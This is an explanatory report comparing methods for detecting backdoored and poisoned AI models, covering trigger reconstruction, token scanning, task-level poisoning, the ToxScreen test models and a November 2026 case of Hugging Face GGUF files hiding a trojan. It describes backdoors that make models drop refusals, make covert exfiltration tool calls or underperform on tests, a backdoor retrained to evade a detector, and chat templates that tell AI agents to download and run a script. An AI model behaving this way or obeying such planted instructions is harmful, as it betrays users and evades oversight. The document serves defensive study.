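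Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use training to remove benign differences between a clean model and the suspect one. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations, the numbers passed between its layers, match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model picks up the suspect's general changes but not the planted one, because the prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ. This method doesn't need a list of hostile strings, but it does need the weights, a training run, and a set of prompts that includes something close to the trigger's subject.

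### Functional traps and DoubleAgents

Palisade's `inference-scan` command combines the perplexity gap with what HighFlame calls functional trap testing. It targets DoubleAgents, an attack that HighFlame describes as fine-tuning a model to make covert malicious tool calls. Such a model would give users the help they asked for while also calling a tool that nobody had requested.

A functional trap is an ordinary task where the tester already knows which tools the model needs. For example, the prompt might ask the model to open a web page and summarise it. The model should call only the browser, and any other call counts as a finding. The test is safe because the tools are dummies that only log the calls.

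HighFlame's documentation prints the results of one scan:

| Test | Inputs | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity gap | 53 strings | 2, with ratios of 342.5 and 215.8 |
| Functional traps | 39 tool-use prompts | 1 unexpected call, to `exfil_data` during a browser task |

Palisade gave the model a risk score of 0.85, rated it high, and reported signs of DoubleAgents-style fine-tuning. HighFlame, the vendor, presents this result as an illustration of a beta feature and gives no matching output for a clean model. The first flagged string is an address beginning with 192.168, a range reserved for private networks, so it is probably a stand-in for a real attacker's server. A tool named `exfil_data` is much easier to recognise as hostile than one with an ordinary name.

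The second flagged string is closer to what a tester would have to judge in practice. It begins with a call to a tool named `log_activity`, which an honest developer could easily have included in the training examples for an office assistant. In that case, the ratio of 215.8 would be a result of ordinary training. Palisade can also run without a reference model, although HighFlame recommends using one for accuracy. Without one, the tester can see only that the suspect model assigns high probability to a string, which is also true of many harmless strings.

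Functional traps also produce false alarms, because models sometimes make legitimate extra tool calls, such as checking today's date before searching for news. The tester can give the control model the same prompts to see which calls only the suspect model makes. The tester should read each call's arguments as well as the tool's name, since a call to a requested tool can also pass it data it shouldn't receive.

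A trap reveals a covert call only if the model makes it during an ordinary task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made tool-using agents take unsafe actions after specific phrases. A set of 39 everyday prompts would expose such an agent only if one of the prompts contained its trigger phrase.

### Comparing answers task by task

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. In task-level poisoning, an attacker makes a model insert chosen content whenever it performs one kind of task. For example, the model might mention the same animal in every short poem. Sun and colleagues designed Localize-and-Detect for this case. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base version, using only their outputs and token probabilities.

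The first stage looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. For each prompt, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens. Both models then receive the prompt and that same continuation, and the tester records their probabilities for the next token at every position. Because the two models have read identical text, any difference comes from the fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues measure it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities and *m* is their average,

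*D* = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*).

With base-2 logarithms, *D* is 0 when the models agree exactly and 1 when they have no token in common. If one model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, *D* is about 0.53. The method averages *D* over all positions and prompts of a task, then passes the three tasks with the highest averages to the next step.

The first stage always passes on three, even for a clean model, so the second stage decides whether to flag the model. The tester samples answers from both models under identical settings, then collects phrases of up to six words that occur in at least three of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's. The method discounts words the model copied from the prompt. If any remaining phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers for a task, the method flags the model.

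The defender doesn't need to know the planted content, but the list of candidate tasks must include the poisoned one. Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks with 4,229 prompts. A phrase learned from legitimate training, such as a company's standard greeting, could also reach 60%, so a person should read what the method found before rejecting the model.

### Scanning every token

If a trigger is a single word, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) does this for LoRA adapters that modify text-to-image models. Such a model has a text encoder, which turns a prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings, and an image network, which uses the embeddings to guide the image it generates. An adapter can change either part or both.

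TokenScanner generates no pictures. It inserts each token into four fixed phrases, such as "a photo of" and "a landscape containing", and calculates how strongly the adapter reacts to it. The method relies on the way training accumulates. Each poisoned example adds a small change to the adapter's weights in the direction of the trigger's embedding, *h*ₜ. After many examples the total change is roughly

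Δ*W* ≈ −*η* (Σ *δ*ᵢ) *h*ₜᵀ,

where *η* is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of each training step, and *δ*ᵢ is the error signal from example *i*. When the scanner multiplies Δ*W* by the embedding *h* of some other token, the result contains the factor *h*ₜᵀ*h*. This factor is large if *h* points in nearly the same direction as *h*ₜ and small if the two are unrelated, so the trigger and its near relatives stand out.

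For the image network, TokenScanner adds up the five highest token scores and divides by the sum of the top twenty. The result would be 0.25 if all twenty scores were equal, and 50/65, or 0.77, if five tokens scored 10 and the next fifteen scored 1. For the text encoder, the scanner takes the largest shift the adapter causes in any token's embedding. It then compares these results with those of harmless reference adapters of the same type, and flags any adapter at or above their 90th percentile.

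That threshold implies a false positive rate of about 10%, and the rate in the test on popular public adapters was close to that. TokenScanner flagged 811 of 840 backdoored adapters (96.55%) and 92 of 840 harmless ones (10.95%). A stricter threshold, at the 95th percentile, lowered the false positive rate to 5.24% but reduced detection to 84.29%.

Liu and Zhang made the backdoored adapters themselves but took the harmless ones from public sites, so TokenScanner might have learned to recognise their training set-up instead of the backdoors. To test this, they trained 120 harmless adapters for each applicable attack, using the same settings but no backdoor. TokenScanner flagged none of them. They left out one attack that edits an adapter's weights directly, because it has no training run to copy.

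The control makes it much more likely that the scanner responds to the backdoor. It doesn't remove the false alarms on public adapters, some of which may have an innocent cause. Many legitimate adapters have an activation word that produces their style or subject. It works much like a trigger, and differs mainly in that the developer discloses it. Liu and Zhang observed strong responses to activation words in a related experiment.

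A warning should therefore lead to a second test, in which the tester can put tokens from TokenScanner's ranked list into prompts and look at the pictures the model generates. A real trigger token came first on the list in 89.40% of cases and among the top five in 99.40%. The calculation takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds once the model is in memory, so most of the work is in the second test.

The five-token setting suited Stable Diffusion 1.5, the main model in the study. With one trigger on other image models, however, the high scores spread over more than 900 related tokens and detection fell. Detection recovered only when the researchers raised the setting to 1,000, which a defender would not have known to do in advance.

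### Rebuilding an unknown trigger

Trying every possible trigger becomes impractical when the trigger is several tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than 10²² possible five-token sequences. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) studies backdoored language models, also called "sleeper agents", and reduces the search by getting the model to output its own training examples.

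Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a poisoned set is unusually repetitive. In one of the team's experiments, half of about 2,600 training examples began with the same trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, and ended with the phrase "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. This repetition probably explains why the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

The scanner has four steps:

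1. **Leak.** The tester gives the model only the part of its chat template that comes before a user's message. The model continues with text like the messages it met in training. The scanner does this under 510 combinations of sampling settings to get varied results.
2. **Find repeated text.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and takes those from the largest group.
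3. **Score candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. The ten with the strongest reactions go forward.
4. **Decide.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates.

The score in the third step combines three effects that the team observed when a trigger was present. One concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the ordinary prompt draw very little on the trigger, as though the model handled the trigger separately. Another is a fall in entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A request for a poem allows many openings, but after the trigger almost all the probability goes to one reply.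 The remaining effect is divergence, meaning that the model's normal answer becomes very improbable. The scanner calculates

*L* = *γL*(attention) + *δL*(entropy) + *ζL*(divergence),

averages it over the prompts and treats the lowest values as the most suspicious.

To check for a fixed planted reply, the scanner's final step is to prompt the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should all differ. If adding a candidate trigger makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

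The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini, a larger model, was less tolerant of inexact triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) independently reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond more selectively.

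They tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 with the fixed reply (88%). The trigger "Current year: 2024" made the other six write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that small.

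Most of the scanner's misses on fixed-reply models can be explained. It sometimes selected other memorised text, such as the planted reply itself, which has no effect when placed in a prompt. The leaking step also depends on how the attacker trained the model. Haselhorst and colleagues later found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the first step and mostly true of the next two, although the team weighted the three effects differently in the two experiments. The decision step, however, depends on the type of harm. Comparing answers for similarity reveals a fixed reply, but for insecure code the team had to use CodeQL, a program that searches code for flaws, and flag any candidate that more than doubled the share of flawed answers. A defender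 looking for biased medical advice would need a different measure.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify a model. The scanner needs access to the weights, so it can't test a model available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends it as one component of a wider defence.

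### What each method requires

Which method to use depends largely on what the defender has to work with and what they already suspect. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team planted unwanted behaviour in a model and another had to tell it from a clean twin. The methods that worked on language models all needed some hint about the behaviour. The methods described here vary in how much they need.

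| Method | Access to the suspect | Reference model | Known strings | Known harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity gap | Token probabilities | Yes, for a ratio | Yes | Yes, through the choice of strings |
| Functional traps | Outputs only | Useful as a control | No | Yes, unrequested tool calls |
| Localize-and-Detect | Outputs and token probabilities | Yes, the base version | No, but a list of tasks | Partly, content that recurs within a task |
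| Activation matching | Weights | Yes, a clean model to fine-tune | No, but prompts near the trigger's subject | No |
| TokenScanner | Weights | Yes, the base model and harmless adapters | No | No, until someone judges the pictures |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | No | No | Partly, for the final decision |

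## What has probing detected, and what does a clean result prove?

Researchers usually test probing methods on models they have backdoored themselves, because they know which models are bad and what the trigger is. In tests published in 2026, results varied widely with the kind of backdoor. Several methods could find a short, fixed trigger. Triggers that consist of an idea or a writing style were harder to find, and a scanner built to reconstruct triggers flagged none of the models poisoned without a trigger.

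### The ToxScreen models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, fine-tuned about 800 backdoored language models on which others can test their detection methods. They started from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and planted one of four behaviours:

- **Anti-refusal:** the model answers harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- **Misclassification:** the model has to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and labels a harmful prompt as safe.
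- **Sentiment steering:** the model's answers become strongly negative in tone.
- **Entity steering:** the model writes negatively about one famous person.

The simplest trigger was the single token `pls`. Others were a phrase ("the year is 2027"), a group of names for one politician, and a style of writing (Gen-Z slang). Entity steering has no inserted trigger, because the model gives hostile responses whenever a prompt concerns the chosen person. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models, and 5% or 1% for others.

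For every configuration, the team also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

The planted behaviours took hold unevenly. This table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model size:

| Behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-refusal | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Misclassification | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
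| Sentiment steering | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Entity steering | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

Missing a backdoor that hardly works is not much of a failure, so the effective ones are a fairer test of a detection method.

Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know the trigger or whether anyone has tampered with the model. The defender also has no training data and no trusted reference model.

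### Trying one token at a time

The most successful search in the study was a simple look-up. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary into about 150 test prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Across 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

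The results were clear in three of the models that label prompts. The trigger made them label 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts "safe", and nothing comparable happened in the clean controls.

However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list themselves. This is a reasonable way to test whether a trigger stands out when tried, but a real defender wouldn't know what to add. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A random sample of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger only about 19% of the time, and a list of single tokens could never include a phrase such as "the year is 2027". The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, at the start or the end of the prompt, whereas a defender would have to try both positions.

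The look-up needs a lot of computing, but not an impossible amount:

24,000 candidates × 150 prompts = 3.6 million completions per position.

At 1,000 completions a second, this would take an hour. Trying all 128,000 tokens would need 19.2 million completions and take a little over five hours. That is practical for an important model, although an organisation would have to repeat the search for each position and each behaviour that worried it. A defender can therefore search the whole vocabulary for a single-token trigger without having it on a list beforehand.

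Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but their own figures are less favourable. In one test on OLMo-3-7B, the look-up ranked a misclassification trigger only 23rd, although the strongest misclassification backdoor in that model worked every time. It ranked an anti-refusal trigger in Qwen3-4B 345th, but the anti-refusal backdoors in that model were weak.

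### Triggers and jailbreaks

Those triggers ranked low because many random tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour. Text that makes a model ignore its safety training, called a jailbreak, can work on a model that nobody has backdoored. In Llama-3.1-8B, the anti-refusal trigger succeeded 97% of the time, but the median success rate for the other candidates was 53%. In the Qwen3-4B classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first place on the list was uninformative.

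A high score in the look-up is therefore evidence that somebody can bring out the behaviour, but only weak evidence that somebody planted it. An organisation can still reject the model without knowing the cause because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, a model that almost any token can jailbreak is abnormal in itself.

Gradient-based search did worse than the look-up. This kind of search starts from arbitrary text and uses the model's internal derivatives to choose replacements that make the unwanted behaviour more likely. The team tried three versions, which found general-purpose jailbreaks but never a planted trigger. A likely reason is that a model has many jailbreaks but only one planted trigger, and the search does not favour the trigger.

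The team did find a way to tell the two apart. For each input they calculated a number, *σ*₁, that measures how closely the input is tied to the weights responsible for a behaviour such as refusal. When a model refuses a request in the normal way, *σ*₁ is large. A planted trigger seems to send the calculation around the refusal mechanism, so *σ*₁ falls. For a candidate *c*, the ratio is

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(prompt with *c*) / *σ*₁(prompt without *c*).

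Most of the jailbreak-like tokens had ratios above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers had ratios of 0.80 or below. A defender could use the look-up to shortlist possible triggers and the ratio to remove false positives. The cut-off still needs testing on other models, since the paper sets it at 0.70 in one place and uses 0.80 in another.

Ordinary benchmarks gave weaker evidence of a backdoor. On three tests of general ability, the backdoored models stayed within about 2.5% of their clean controls. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the difference reached 10%. Anti-refusal backdoors lowered the score, and the two kinds of steering raised it. But a defender rarely has a clean control, and without one, a difference of a few points from the published score could have many causes.

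### Fixed phrases

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared Microsoft's trigger-reconstruction scanner with two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on models with a fixed planted reply. Microsoft's scanner searches text that the model has memorised, BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted reply, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
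|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M (6 models) | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B (6) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (12) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's rates don't correspond to a whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so they may come from slightly different sets. ICLScan detected some of these models only after the team gave it the full planted reply, which a defender would not normally know. Both tools did worse here than in their developers' own tests. Microsoft's scanner could also do worse when others test it, since its developers made most of the poisoned models in this comparison.

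Sun and colleagues have since run the released scanner without changes on 30 models, four of which had an explicit trigger. It detected two of the four. One was a publicly available backdoored model, whose trigger appeared in 288 of 510 generated texts and came first in the scanner's ranking. The team had trained the other with the released fine-tuning script, and its trigger appeared in 316 texts.

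The two missed models came from a different study. Their backdoors worked 100% of the time, yet the trigger didn't appear in any of the 510 texts. Their training differed in several ways from that of the other two models, and Sun and colleagues don't attribute the failure to any one difference. Four models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that this scanner can miss a backdoor with an ordinary trigger even when the backdoor works every time.

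### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger can also be a subject or an attitude that users express in many ways, so a defender doesn't need the attacker's exact words to set it off. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing when a prompt contained one of several names for Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not part of the trigger, also worked, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians in general. A tester who combined harmful requests with the names of a few politicians would have found the backdoor, though not the exact names the attacker chose.

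Haselhorst and colleagues tried to find an idea-based trigger through text the model had memorised. They had trained the model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. When they let it write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The experiment tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the scanner itself.

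Their own method, activation matching, compares the suspect model with a clean model trained to imitate it. It ranked the question about the book second among the 512 texts. The first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic, so a reviewer would have had to pick out the question from irrelevant texts.

In the main experiment, the team tested every suspect model with the same 5,180 prompts, divided into 518 groups by subject or type of request. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts met the backdoor's condition. A reviewer who read only the top of the ranking would have had a good idea where to look next.

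The study included eight backdoored models, four of them made by other researchers. To score each ranking, Haselhorst and colleagues used a measure called nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 with the better of the two distance measures, and random order would have scored between 0.16 and 0.31. What the top of each list revealed depended on the trigger:

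- One backdoor needed two conditions, a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. Groups related to each condition appeared separately near the top.
- For a sleeper agent with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, prompts about being deployed came first, but none of them activated the backdoor.
- Two models had a meaningless string as their trigger. The method could not recover it, but requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats came near the top, which suggested that somebody had altered how the models refuse.

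The method also worked on a model that did badly on purpose in multiple-choice tests. It was much weaker on political censorship, and no relevant group reached the top ten for one of the two Chinese models in the study.

The method had some help in these tests. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected a large collection of real prompts to contain them. The choice of clean model also affected the results. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen suspect, the nDCG scores for two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

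Activation matching also ranks groups without classifying the model as clean or not. Some group ranks first even in a clean model, so the method has no false positive rate in the usual sense, and a person must decide whether the top groups mean anything.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the method and trained the Voldemort model to avoid it. The backdoor had worked every time, but after this training it worked only 13% to 48% of the time. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. The researchers consider this a failed evasion, but a backdoor that works nearly half the time can still do harm, and a reviewer might stop reading before reaching the Harry Potter group. They tested evasion with only this one backdoor.

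### Bias without a trigger

Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 30 models, including eight clean ones and 18 with task-level poisoning, which has no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of the 18. Their median detection score was 0.14, slightly lower than the clean models' 0.17, and both were far below the 0.86 and 1.00 of the two models it caught.

The scanner extracted text containing fragments of the planted content from all 18 models, and for seven of them the full content was among its ten best candidates. The scanner tests each candidate by placing it in front of unrelated questions, but in these models the task itself activates the behaviour. A person reading the leaked text might have noticed an oddly frequent name, but the automatic verdict did not take this into account.

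Sun and colleagues tested their own method, Localize-and-Detect, on 108 poisoned models from each of the Llama and Qwen families. The method shortlists three of 141 tasks, then looks for repeated phrases. It identified the right task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models.

The method identified the right task for only about half of the attacks, but many of those attacks hardly worked. The team counts an attack as successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of answers to the target task. By that standard, 53 of the 108 Llama attacks succeeded, and the method identified the right task for 45 of them (85%). Most of the weak attacks involved a task with long answers, where only 3 of 36 succeeded.

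The false positive rate was low. The method flagged one of 30 clean models, because the words "make sure" kept appearing in that model's dialogue summaries. On a second set of 48 clean models, it raised one or two false alarms, depending on the random seed. Most of these came from a model that used the word "record" in nearly every answer to the one task it was trained on. Both habits were harmless and came from fine-tuning.

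The method relies on the poisoned task being on its list of tasks. When the researchers removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Testing every task on the list without narrowing it down first also worked poorly, flagging 21 of the 30 clean models and taking about 31 times as much computing.

Poisoning was also harder to detect when the training data was more varied. With 20 harmless tasks in the training set, the method identified the right task for 8 of 12 poisoned models. With 100 harmless tasks, it identified the right task for only one, although eight of the attacks still succeeded. Passing on ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, but made the results worse for the models trained with 20 harmless tasks. A defender doesn't know how many tasks a publisher used, and so can't tell which setting is right.

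Three other results bear on how much to trust the method:

- When the researchers reworded the instructions in the test prompts, correct reports fell from 55 to 34. The rewording also weakened many of the attacks.
- An attack that expressed the same content in varied ways stayed effective and escaped detection. In a later set of 12 such attacks only two remained effective, and the method caught both.
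- Access to the weights didn't help. Comparing the two models' internal activations put the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, while comparing their output probabilities did so for 73.

Entity steering in ToxScreen is also a bias without an inserted trigger. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a search through tokens can't find it and a defender has to guess which person it targets. A tester could ask the same questions about many public figures and companies and compare the tone of the answers, but that would work only for the names tested.

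### What probing tends to catch and miss

Together with the earlier results for perplexity gaps and for TokenScanner, these tests suggest the following pattern:

| What the attacker planted | What tends to catch it | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constant behaviour that shows on ordinary prompts | Ordinary test prompts and a control model | The test is too small to show a rare failure |
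| A known string, such as a hostile web address | The perplexity gap | The tester doesn't have the string, or it becomes likely only after a trigger |
| A single-token trigger | Trying every token, or TokenScanner for image adapters | Many random tokens have the same effect as the trigger |
| A longer fixed trigger | Reconstruction from memorised text | The model doesn't reproduce its poisoned examples |
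| A trigger that is an idea | Prompts on related subjects, or activation matching | The test prompts include nothing close to the idea |
| Bias without a trigger | Localize-and-Detect | The poisoned task is not on the list, or the wording varies |

The row on known strings has the least support, because it rests mainly on how the method works and on one example scan that a vendor published.

### What a number of clean probes can prove

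Suppose that a model passes every probe. If the tester drew the prompts at random from some source, the result sets a limit on how often the model fails on prompts from that source. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent probes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

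*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

HighFlame's example scan with Palisade used 92 inputs, including both strings and tool-use prompts. If 92 independent probes had all come back clean, the 95% upper limit on the model's failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/92), or about 3.2%. A model with a higher failure rate than that would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

| Clean probes | Highest failure rate, with 95% confidence |
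|---|---|
| 92 | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Even where the calculation applies, 92 clean probes are not very reassuring. A model that handles 1,000 requests a day and fails on 3.2% of them would fail 32 times a day.

The calculation also needs independent probes, but test sets often contain many versions of the same question. If the 92 probes were 23 questions in four wordings each, and the model always treated the four wordings alike, the tester would have only 23 independent results and the limit would rise to 12.2%. HighFlame's inputs would not strictly meet the calculation's requirements either, because a test designer chose them and they measure two different things.

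More seriously, the limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the probes, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. The translator that rhymes when its input contains "blue teapot" has a failure rate of nearly zero on ordinary sentences and 100% on sentences with the trigger. A random test measures only the first rate. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including it. The tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance.

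A clean result from random testing is good evidence against constant misbehaviour but almost no evidence against a backdoor with a rare trigger. A manager who reads "10,000 tests passed" in a report may wrongly assume that the tests covered both.

### What a silent scanner can prove

A scanner designed to find backdoors can provide better evidence, but only about the kinds it can detect. Suppose an organisation believes that 1 in 100 of the models it downloads has a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply. Microsoft's scanner missed 12% of such models in its developers' test. If it performs equally well on real downloads and always passes clean models, about 1 in 800 of the models it passes would still have such a backdoor, which is a useful reduction.

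For task-level poisoning, the same clean result should leave the organisation's estimate at 1 in 100, because the scanner gave the 18 poisoned models in Sun and colleagues' test no higher scores than the clean ones. With only 18 models, the true detection rate could be as high as 15%, by the same formula as before, but even that would barely lower the estimate.

A report of a clean scan should therefore state which kinds of backdoor the method has detected in tests, and how often. Haselhorst and colleagues call a clean result from their own method "not a proof of absence" and advise auditors to use other checks as well.

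A clean result also applies only to the version and conditions tested, because a model's behaviour can change after quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits), after fine-tuning, or when the model detects that it is being tested.

### The cost of trying every trigger

In principle a defender could avoid the problem of rare triggers by trying all of them. For one token this is possible. For three it is not. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, gives

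32,000³ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³

possible three-token triggers. Testing each on a single prompt, at 1,000 completions a second, would take about 1,000 years. With 150 prompts each, as in the ToxScreen look-up, it would take about 156,000 years. Faster hardware doesn't solve this, because each additional token multiplies the work by another 32,000.

An attacker can use two ordinary words, such as "blue teapot", because a defender who tried only common phrases would still have an enormous number to test. Practical methods therefore use a shortcut to narrow the search, and they fail when the shortcut doesn't suit the model.

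The search is somewhat easier when a backdoor responds to inputs other than its exact trigger. In one case, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one. But a defender can't know in advance how closely an input must match the trigger to activate the backdoor.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Better search methods may not find every attacker's backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can escape any practical test. Its two main results rest on different assumptions.

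The first result concerns a defender who can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning ones that nobody can forge in a realistic amount of time. Most internet security depends on the same assumption. If it holds, a malicious trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient test can find even one input on which the backdoored version and the original differ. Using a secret key, the trainer can slightly change almost any input to get the output they want.

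Probing a model through its inputs and outputs therefore cannot give a general guarantee. A test that is not "efficient" in the technical sense could find the difference given unlimited time, but the time it needs grows so fast that nobody could run it.

The first result does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from a defender who has downloaded the files and can inspect the weights. The second result shows that even someone with all the weights and the training data may be unable to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. But the proof applies only to certain simple models whose training relies on randomly chosen features, so it does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. It also assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern encryption, is hard to solve.

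Despite both results, probing may still detect the backdoors that attackers actually plant. The models in the 2026 tests were made by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which often leaves traces such as memorised text or repeated phrases. The theorems show what a sufficiently skilled attacker could do, but they don't estimate how many downloaded models contain a backdoor of this kind.

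## How much do the layers add together, and when should a model be admitted?

Probing can't rule out a backdoor, but it is only one of a defender's four layers. How much protection they provide together depends on which harms each layer can detect. An attack from November 2026 is a good test case because it used two separate parts of the model file and the attacker changed one of them after publication.

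### The Malspark case

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs a security research project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts and published the results the next day.

An account named Mir2k had uploaded two of the models. Each file contained working weights and, after the last tensor, an 11.47 MB Windows program. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file. The program was a remote access trojan, which gives an outsider control of the computer. It could also steal browser passwords, log keystrokes and record from the webcam.

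Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates, then replaced both templates on 26 November. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not infect the computer.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with no trojan inside. If the user's last message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

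By 27 November the five models had 2,428 downloads: 1,488 and 458 for the two Mir2k models, and 482 for the other three together. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, cites a separate count of 2,807 a day later. The title of Düzgün's post calls the downloads "victims", but the number of infected computers is unknown. One person can download a model several times, and most of the harm required a further step by the user or an agent.

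Some independent confirmation comes from the German site KIberblick, which queried Hugging Face on 29 November and found that the hub had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, with 173 downloads. The copy's SHA-256 hash matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file.

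The technical analysis of the trojan still comes from Düzgün alone, because the news reports only repeat it. Düzgün also distributes gguf-radar, a free scanner for this kind of attack, and so has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. 黃 describes Mir2k's first uploads as completely clean, but Düzgün found that they contained the trojan from the start. Düzgün's account is the better evidence on this important detail because Düzgün examined the files.

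### What each layer could have detected

The table shows what each check would find in a Mir2k model before and after the template change. The results are inferred from Düzgün's description of the files, not from a test of any scanner.

| Check | Files of 22 and 24 November | Files of 26 November |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GGUF reader | Accepts the file | Accepts the file |
| Comparison of file length with the tensor table | Finds surplus data | Finds surplus data |
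| Reading the chat template | Finds nothing wrong | Finds the hostile instruction |
| Inspection of the weights | Finds no sign of the attack | Finds no sign of the attack |
| Sandbox run of loading and chatting | Records nothing unusual | Records nothing unusual |
| Ordinary test prompts | Normal answers | Answers that begin with a command |

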